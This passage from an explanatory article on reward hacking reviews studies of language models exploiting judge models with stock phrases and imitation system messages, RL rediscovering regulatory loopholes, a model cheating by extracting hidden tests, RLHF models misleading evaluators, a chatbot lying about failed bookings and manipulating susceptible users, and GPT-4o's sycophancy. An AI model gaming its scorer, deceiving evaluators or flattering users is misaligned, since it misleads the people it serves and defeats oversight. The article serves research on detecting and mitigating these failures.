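N is the number of answers per step, which was 256 in their experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. A second language model, the judge, was given the right answer and used to check whether the policy's answer matched it. Earlier studies had shown that such judges sometimes accept replies without any mathematics, such as stray punctuation, a stock opening phrase or a bare claim to be correct. The team sorted these replies into 14 patterns and measured how often each judge accepted each pattern.

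Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the untrained policy matched any of the patterns. Even with a judge that accepted all of them, the combined exposure would have been below 0.03, and three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The team therefore seeded the patterns before reinforcement learning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how often judges accepted it.

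In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy began to exploit the judge. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest production rate in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in these runs. The first patterns to spread had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they did so, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

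The 12 successes are less independent than they look, because the runs shared three starting policies. Acceptance rate alone also predicted reasonably well whether a pattern would spread. In the four judges' core runs, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97% of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in 94%. Six further runs provided a sharper test. Each had only two seeded patterns, chosen so that exposure ranked them differently from one of its two factors. The team recorded its predicted winners beforehand, and all six were correct. The table shows one of the two runs in each setting.

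| Pattern exploited first: produced, accepted, exposure | Other pattern: produced, accepted, exposure |
|---|---|
| Claim of authority: 2.1%, 61%, 3.33 | Unsupported claim of proof: 0.6%, 90%, 1.35 |
| Stray punctuation: 2.5%, 69%, 4.33 | Stock opening phrase: 0.7%, 86%, 1.46 |
| Unsupported claim of proof: 1.4%, 90%, 3.23 | Imitation system message: 1.9%, 30%, 1.43 |

In the first row, the judge accepted about 21% of the policy's answers, and accepted answers with the winning pattern made up about 1.3% of all its answers. A filter that kept every accepted answer would have left this exploit in about 6% of the answers it kept. Training instead pushed the exploit past the team's threshold for exploitation by step 60, and no other pattern displaced it.

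All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved in five to seven, there was none. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to each problem and compares their rewards within the group. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the group, each accepted answer counts towards the update with a weight of

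$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

At q = 0.2 the weight is 1.87, and at q = 0.64 it is 0.70. An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as hard on difficult problems, where it was often the only success in its group. The two sets of problems also drew on different sources in different proportions, which might explain some of the contrast. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a concern for a task like rocket design, where honest successes are rare.

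An exploit spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. Li and colleagues derive a similar condition for wrong answers shared between prompts. The condition also explains some cases where a second exploit later replaced the first. As the first exploit fills the groups, the average acceptance rate approaches that exploit's own, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can spread. In all six runs where a second pattern spread later, it had a higher acceptance rate than the first. Three of those runs had two seeded patterns, and in these the second had started with an exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46. Reinforcement learning can therefore begin with the most accessible exploit and move on to a better-scoring one if the policy still samples it. In one run the better-scoring pattern had disappeared from the outputs, and the first exploit was not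 replaced.

Developers can use exposure to predict the first exploit only among patterns they already know about. A larger policy might find others, and Lyu and colleagues had to plant the ones they studied. Even blocking a correctly predicted exploit may not delay exploitation for long. When they blocked the pattern that the policy had previously exploited, another took off only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in another.

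### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) directly compare the search methods at equal budget in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated settings in which a language model proposes plans under a set of rules and earns points for the outcome. In 32 settings, the rules come from real regulations with their later amendments removed. Each amendment had closed a known loophole, so the researchers could count how many loopholes a search rediscovered. The other 40 contain planted loopholes, half in realistic institutions and half in the same institutions moved to invented worlds. The researchers asked the model for a high score and never mentioned loopholes.

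Each method could produce 60 plans per setting. Reinforcement learning used ten rounds of six plans. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, another model added a new rule against it to the next round's prompt. Repeated prompting received the same new rules but did not change the model's weights. Evolutionary search had the language model combine and alter high-scoring plans. Best-of-n drew all 60 plans at once without feedback, and its loophole count covers all of them, not only the highest-scoring plan.

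| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes, realistic | Planted loopholes, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with new rules | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

On the real regulations, reinforcement learning recovered 61% of the known loopholes and best-of-n 54%. On the invented worlds, best-of-n recovered more. Over all 72 settings, reinforcement learning averaged 56% and best-of-n 53%, so the evidence for a general advantage is slight. Training seems to have helped the model use the feedback, because reinforcement learning beat repeated prompting in every column, by 18 points on the real regulations but only about one point on the invented worlds.

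Undirected sampling did surprisingly well for such a small sample. Many of these loopholes were evidently common in the model's ordinary output, perhaps because its training text discussed the real ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about exploits that occur once in a million answers, where the choice of search method should matter most.

Reinforcement learning also kept finding new loopholes after earlier ones were closed. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five settings. Scores mostly peaked early, but each run kept accumulating loopholes, reaching between 12 and 65 distinct ones. Later plans often kept the same exploit and changed the wording to comply with the new rules. A KL penalty made little difference in three settings where the team tried it.

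All of these scores come from a simulation in which the language model Gemini 3 Flash translated each plan into actions, worked out their consequences and awarded points. The model also decided whether each plan matched a historical loophole, and its decisions agreed with those of human annotators in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The annotators accepted about 90% of its translations into actions. No regulator or court assessed the plans, so a recovered loophole might not have worked in practice, even though it earned points in the simulation and is described in an amendment.

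The policy might also have learned the simulator's quirks instead of the weaknesses in the rules. To check, the researchers showed it pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It chose correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, so it had apparently found the loopholes without being able to predict its scorer.

### Sampling from a model that reasons about its scorer

More capable models can work out how someone will score them. Within a single draw, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can consider several approaches, identify how a test checks the result and choose the approach most likely to pass. When this happens, sampling from the base distribution is no longer undirected, because the draw itself includes a search for high scores.

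Best-of-n is still guaranteed to multiply expected harm by at most n, but the base rate is now much higher. If a model looks for a flaw in its scorer in one attempt out of ten and finds one half the time, exploits make up 5% of its output. If those exploits outscore everything else, best-of-16 returns an exploit in 56% of searches, compared with 0.0016% when exploits occur once in a million draws.

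Measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much cheating can affect a score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Examples included attempts to uncover hidden tests and to extract hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

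| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in both. Counting every pass as a success gives the proxy score, including whatever the exploits contributed. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The suite also has few tasks of this length, with only five of 228 meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according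 to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, which suggests that the 270-hour figure reflects exploits much more than skill. METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. The post doesn't establish how often that reasoning led to cheating, or whether reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

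A written instruction can steer the draws in a similar way without changing the model's weights. In a case Wahi reports, an automated search revised the prompt of a system that looked for defects and explained its findings. One revision adopted the vocabulary preferred by a judge model, which raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23% to 80% but didn't change the accuracy of the reported defects. Every later answer drawn with that prompt exploits the judge in the same way, even if nobody selects among the answers.

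When a policy can model its scorer, results from weaker policies may be a poor guide to its behaviour. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their fitted curves might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy. The curves describe policies that came across a reward model's errors by sampling. A policy that reasons about where the errors probably are could reach them after far fewer samples, and at a much smaller divergence, than the curves predict.

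## Does the approval of real people have such maxima?

Most of the experiments described so far searched against a learned score and used another program to stand in for the true value. They measured the score's prediction errors but did not show whether a search can also find errors in human judgement, which a final review is unlikely to catch.

### Training on human judgement

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

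For the reading task, the team ran reinforcement learning against two different reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This crude score agreed with individual evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

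Human evaluators then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each argument, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
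|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there comes from its mistakes becoming more convincing. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

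The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on tests. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though none of those tests had appeared in training. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

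Three minutes is very short for a passage that takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a careful reader would have been fooled. But the task-specific reward model had learned from people who had no time limit, and this more careful training data did not prevent the problem.

### Training on users' ratings

In ordinary RLHF, the policy has no information about the particular annotator who will judge an answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many annotators share. A chatbot trained on its users' ratings has some information about the person rating it, because the conversation contains clues about the user.

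Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model does with those clues. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. In one setting, it told the user that it had booked a ticket when the booking tool had failed. In another, it encouraged users who wanted to use drugs or steal.

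The team then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting susceptible, with backgrounds that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and gave sensible ratings. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training.

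Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

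The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers. It can't show how many real users would reward them, because the researchers built this susceptibility into the simulation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that even a very small share of such users would be enough for training to have this effect.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, a milder version of this problem appeared in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

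OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially judged that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. That assessment doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

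Several tests missed the problem:

- Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and none of those required for release measured flattery.
- A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the reason.

OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly repeated the measurement that training had just optimised. Garrabrant's procedure B has the same weakness. The only warning came from the expert testers, whose impressions were more independent.

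OpenAI concluded that it should block a release over problems such as deception or personality even when the measurements look good. It also added tests for flattery and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first statement, in which it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

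### An adversary trained on a model of human choices

A more direct way to look for weaknesses in people is to build a model of how they behave, search for whatever exploits the model, and try the result on real people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did this with three simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020).

In the first, a player repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether the chosen square gave a reward. Before each choice, an adversary decided which squares would give a reward, trying to make the player favour one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The researchers fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people, trained the adversary against that network by reinforcement learning, and then had the adversary play against 157 new people.

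The network that imitated people chose the target square 76.4% of the time and real people chose it 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference. About three quarters of the effect therefore carried over from the model to real people. The adversary placed rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm used a different strategy, and got the network that imitated people to choose the target square only 58.1% of the time.

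In the second game, players had to press a key for most shapes but not for a rare one. When the adversary chose the timing of the rare shapes, people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random. In the third game, players decided how much money to entrust to the adversary over ten rounds. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round.

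This is strong evidence that a search against a model of people can find something that works on people. But it isn't clear that the players in the first game judged badly. The adversary exploited their limited information. They never saw the rewards on the square they hadn't chosen, so it was reasonable to prefer the square that had given them rewards.

Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that an adversary may push the model of people into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions are poor. They kept the network very small to reduce this risk. A larger network might have fitted human choices more closely, but it might also have had more quirks that no person shares and that the adversary could exploit.

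### Images that change what people see

The adversarial examples behind Garrabrant's hunch fool image classifiers. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that such images also have a small effect on people, whom researchers had long assumed to be immune. Participants compared two nearly identical versions of a photograph, for as long as they liked, and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. One version contained a faint pattern that made neural networks more likely to classify it as a cat, and people chose that version about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, the other version contained the same pattern in mirror image, so the amount of added noise can't explain the preference.

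Earlier evidence was disputed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on several kinds of adversarial image fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details of the experiment, such as which labels people could choose from. Those experiments asked people to label an image. Veerabadran and colleagues instead asked people to compare two images with the same visible object, which can detect a much weaker influence.

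Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a far larger effect by instead guiding the search with networks trained to resist small adversarial changes. For each photograph, they searched for a change of limited size that would alter the network's label. People then saw the altered photograph for a fifth of a second and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

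With changes of length 30 in a space of 150,528 pixel values, people gave the original label only about 10% of the time. When the search aimed for a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Random changes of this size do not affect what people see, and changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) extends this approach by using models aligned with human perception to generate images meant to shift people's decisions.

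So there are images close to almost any photograph that people see as something else, and random sampling would practically never find them. Ford and colleagues found a similar result for classifiers, and their geometric argument applies in principle to people too. But it is debatable whether the people were wrong, because the altered pictures often contain recognisable features of the new animal. Someone who reports a bird may be describing the picture accurately. The experiments also concern what people see at a glance, which is quite different from approving a plan.

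### Persuasion by current models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far current models can change people's views. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the topics and could win up to £1,000, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

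In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and the AI model by about 21p.

Much of the advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Limiting a model to human length and speed cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and the model then did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

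Being persuaded by 37 facts isn't a mistake if the facts are right and relevant, and these policy questions have no agreed true answer to score the change against. It is more worrying that accuracy mattered little. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted the change in people's views better than the number of accurate claims did. How much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

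The researchers got these results without searching for a special message. They used existing models and instructed them to provide information, a strategy that had worked well in earlier studies. Optimising the wording against people's reactions might produce a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Common weaknesses and rare ones

The earlier distinction between common exploits and rare, fragile ones can also be applied to people.

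| Weakness | Rare without a search? | Fragile? |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing arguments for wrong answers (Wen and colleagues) | No, the untrained models already misled people often | No, most evaluators did worse, on many different questions |
| Encouragement aimed at susceptible users (Williams and colleagues) | Yes at first, in most settings | No, it worked on many susceptible users, all simulated |
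| Flattery (OpenAI) | No | No |
| Timed rewards (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Probably | Not tested, but it worked on new people |
| Altered photographs (Gaziv and colleagues) | Yes, among random changes of the same size | Not tested, but it worked on many viewers |
| Faint patterns in photographs (Veerabadran and colleagues) | Probably | Partly tested, and the effect was weak in any case |
| Large numbers of claims (Hackenburg and colleagues) | No | No, it worked on all ten topics and in 45 of 49 subgroups |

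None of these studies shows a rare and fragile exploit of human approval, such as a rocket drawing that wins over its reviewer but loses its effect when someone redraws it. The altered photographs come closest, because they are certainly rare.

The failure to find such exploits is weak evidence that people don't have them, because the methods were poorly suited to finding them. A search that works through a model of people can reliably find only the errors that the model shares with them. Gaziv and colleagues used networks trained to ignore small changes, which are a poor guide to images whose effect depends on small details. Ordinary networks make many errors that depend on such details, but people hardly share them.

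Searching against people directly takes a lot of their time. Suppose a fragile exploit occurs once in a million answers. Showing each of a million answers to one person for three minutes would take 50,000 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' entire human study.

To test this adequately, researchers would choose a task whose right answers are known independently, search for answers that people approve of, and measure how often ordinary sampling produces anything similar. To test fragility, they would reword each winning answer without changing its meaning and show the two versions to separate groups who had taken no part in the search. The original version needs a new group too, because regressional Goodhart alone would make the winners' approval drop on a second measurement. With only 20 people per version, a large drop, say from 90% approval to 50%, would be a difference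 of about three standard errors.

The test would also need a comparison set of answers that reached the same approval through sampling alone. If rewording harmed both sets equally, the fragility would not be due to the search. Comparing the true values of the two sets would answer Garrabrant's original question for human approval, which none of these studies has answered.

### Can people think again?

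Unlike a reward model, which gives the same input the same score until someone retrains it, a person can take longer, ask a colleague or change her mind. One could therefore argue that the studies above show only that people's first reactions are exploitable, and that considered approval might be much safer.

Wen and colleagues' study partly supports this. In its reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the right answers. In its programming task, the right answers came from an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people who also had no time limit, whereas the evaluators typically wrote two or three. More time and more people therefore settled questions that a hurried individual often got wrong. But the groups who settled the reading questions did not face a model trained to argue for the wrong answer.

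Consulting others helps only if most of them are right. Suppose three evaluators judge a wrong answer independently, each with the same chance of accepting it, and the majority decides. The acceptance rate was 41% before training with the task-specific reward model, and at that rate the majority would accept 37% of wrong answers. After training the rate was 65%, and the majority would accept 72%. So a vote that reduces errors on ordinary answers can increase them on optimised ones. Discussion may work better than voting, since one person who spots the flaw can explain it to the others.

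When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This looks more like ordinary fading than like people recognising bad arguments, since it happened with both kinds of persuader. The fading also came too late to affect anything participants had done in the meantime, such as giving money.

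The flattering version of GPT-4o is a more encouraging case. It did well in a short trial, but after a few days of wider use OpenAI judged its behaviour unacceptable. However, anyone who compares a few conversations can see flattery, while readers might not re-examine a message that had deceived them.

People's ability to change their minds is also a weakness that a fixed reward model doesn't have. A system that interacts with people can change what they approve of, while a search against a fixed score can only look for options that already score well. Among people who at first opposed a policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulated settings, the chatbot learned to encourage users to try something harmful because those who did had a good experience and gave it higher ratings.

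In standard RLHF, an evaluator's second thoughts are unlikely to help. If she later realises that she was wrong, the score stays the same unless someone collects her new verdict and uses it in retraining.

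## Which changes to the search lower the risk, and what do they cost?

Correcting a proxy takes new judgements and more training, and the corrected proxy will still have errors. Developers can also change the search so that it depends less on the proxy being right. All such changes have a drawback, because restricting the search to avoid unknown exploits usually also excludes some unknown good options.

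### Stopping early

The simplest way to lower the risk is to search less. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted give a rough estimate of how much true value is lost by stopping too early or too late. With distance measured by the square root of the KL divergence, best-of-n keeps 75% of the peak gain in true value if it goes half as far as the peak, and none if it goes twice as far. Reinforcement learning keeps 85% at half the distance and 61% at twice the distance.

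With best-of-n, if the true value peaks at 150 samples, about six samples are enough to go half the distance to the peak. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is should therefore prefer to stop too early rather than too late. A second evaluator that the search never uses can help to find the peak. Its score will level off or fall when the search begins to exploit errors that only the first evaluator makes, but will keep rising if both make the same errors.

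A KL penalty is the usual way to restrain reinforcement learning. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked no better than early stopping, and it can fail badly when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. One reason for both results is that a policy can shift probability onto rare outputs with only a small increase in KL divergence.

### A higher charge for rare outputs

The chi-squared divergence is another measure of how far a policy π has moved from its base distribution π₀:

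$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi_0(x)\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}-1\right)^2$$

Suppose a class of outputs has a small probability p under the base distribution, and the policy raises that probability to a much larger value ε. The KL divergence is then roughly ε log(ε/p), and the chi-squared divergence is roughly ε²/p. For a fixed ε, as the class gets rarer, the chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to 1/p, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. The table gives both divergences for a policy that moves 1% of its outputs onto one class.

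| Share of the class under the base distribution | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 100,000 |

Making the class a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, less than doubles the KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by 1,000. Limiting the chi-squared divergence therefore stops a policy from gaining a fixed amount of heavy-tailed reward at ever smaller KL divergence. In the earlier example of a 15-point gain, choosing rarer and more extreme exploits cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from 100,000 to 100 million.

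Chi-squared divergence also gives a more useful limit on the proxy error W. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|E_\pi[W]-E_{\pi_0}[W]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(W)\;\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Wahi's limit for KL divergence depends on the range of possible errors, which nobody knows. This one depends on the variance of the error over ordinary outputs, which a developer can estimate by checking a sample. The estimate can still be badly wrong. An error of 1,000 points on one output in a million adds about 1 to the variance, but most samples would miss it.

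Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn this reasoning into a guarantee about true value in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with the true value under a reference policy, which plays the part of the base distribution. Write r for that correlation, σ for standard deviations under the reference policy and Δ for the change that optimisation produces. Then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

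The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the true value plus a remainder uncorrelated with it, then applies the inequality above to the remainder. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and a policy raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true value must have risen by at least 0.7 standard deviations. If the divergence is 12 instead, or if it stays at 4 but the correlation is 0.5, the formula does not guarantee any rise in the true value.

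For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences from the reference policy in how often the system reaches each situation and what it does there. RLHF usually penalises differences in the choice of the next action, but a small difference in one action can lead to situations the reference policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one in four settings, including RLHF.

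Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bring chi-squared divergence to sampling in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* The distribution that best trades the proxy score against a chi-squared penalty has the form

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{U(y)-\tau}{\beta}\right)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty and τ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight of an answer grows in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If ordinary answers score one point above the cutoff, an exploit with a ten-point lead gets 11 times their weight. With a KL penalty and β = 1, it would get about 22,000 times their weight. Their method approximates this distribution by drawing answers from the model and rejecting some at random, and they prove that its results do not deteriorate as the number of samples grows.

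The drawback is that the formula treats rare good outputs the same as rare bad ones. If one default rocket design in a billion works, a policy that returns working rockets even 1% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of 100,000, however accurate the proxy is. Ordinary best-of-n has a divergence of about n/2, so a strict limit also rules out large samples. A strict limit therefore suits a chatbot whose ordinary answers are already decent, but not a search for something the base distribution almost never produces.

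### Distrusting unfamiliar options

A more selective approach restrains the search only where the proxy is likely to be wrong. One way to find these places is to check where the reward models in an ensemble disagree. The search can then use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested in 2023 did best when their members came from different pretraining runs, but such ensembles take more compute to build.

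Simple algebra shows why shared errors survive. Write each model's score as

$$U_i = V + C + e_i$$

where C is an error that all the models make and eᵢ is peculiar to one of them. Averaging shrinks the private errors and leaves C untouched. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

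With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more can't take it below 0.5σ². A penalty for disagreement doesn't reduce the shared error, C, because C cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The penalty removes options with large private errors from the top of the ranking, and options with large shared errors take their place. This is why the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues still produced lists and copied passages.

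Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity with a single reward model. They train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on ordinary answers from the language model. On answers unlike those, the predictor should do badly, so its error serves as a warning. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest value of

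$$U(y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(y)-T(y)\rVert^2$$

where T(y) is the reward model's internal signal for answer y, P(y) is the prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the predictor requires no human labels. Using it costs about as much as scoring the answers again.

The idea reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations that a predictor gets wrong. The predictor usually learns to match the output of a random network, but Yu and colleagues found that the reward model's own signals worked better as the target. At 512 samples on a set of school maths problems, the best version with those signals reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the best version with a random network.

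A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote the answers. The predictor was trained only on the school problems, so the other two tasks test whether it works on tasks it wasn't trained on. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any sample size, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Score used to pick the answer | School maths | Harder maths | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
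| Reward model with the penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school maths and also raised the peak, so it sacrificed no accuracy on that task. But picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model (last row) beat the reward model in all six comparisons, and beat the combination on both of the other tasks. On those two tasks the reward model's scores did more harm than good, and much of the penalty's benefit probably came from reducing their influence. The experiment is good evidence that familiarity is a useful signal when the reward model is weak, but it is less clear how much familiarity would add to a strong one.

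Penalising unfamiliar answers probably works well on maths problems because right answers resemble one another more than wrong answers do. In rocket design, the best option may be the strangest, and the penalty would remove it. The penalty also has no effect on exploits common in ordinary output, such as long answers, because the predictor has seen many of them.

Yu and colleagues consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. (Block co-wrote both papers.) Yu and colleagues' own guarantee covers only a simplified case in which the true value is a linear function of the answer's features. Their tests also use only best-of-n, which draws its answers without regard to the penalty. A gradient search could follow the penalised score towards exploits that the predictor rates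 as familiar, and the experiments don't test how well the penalty would hold up against this.

### Approval as a final test

Garrabrant preferred to leave human approval out of the search so that it could still be used to test the result. Machine learning researchers similarly train a model on some of their data and reserve the rest to check whether it has learned something general. If they also train on the reserved data, the check becomes much less informative.

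*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) similarly argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a "helper" model, which trains or supervises it, if it is trained to raise the helper's output than if that output has little to do with its goal. A tool that inspects a network's internals for signs of trouble is therefore safer, as long as nobody trains the network to satisfy it. The danger also grows with the main system's ability and the computing power available to develop an exploit. A system that understands its own situation may exploit a helper even without being trained to do so.

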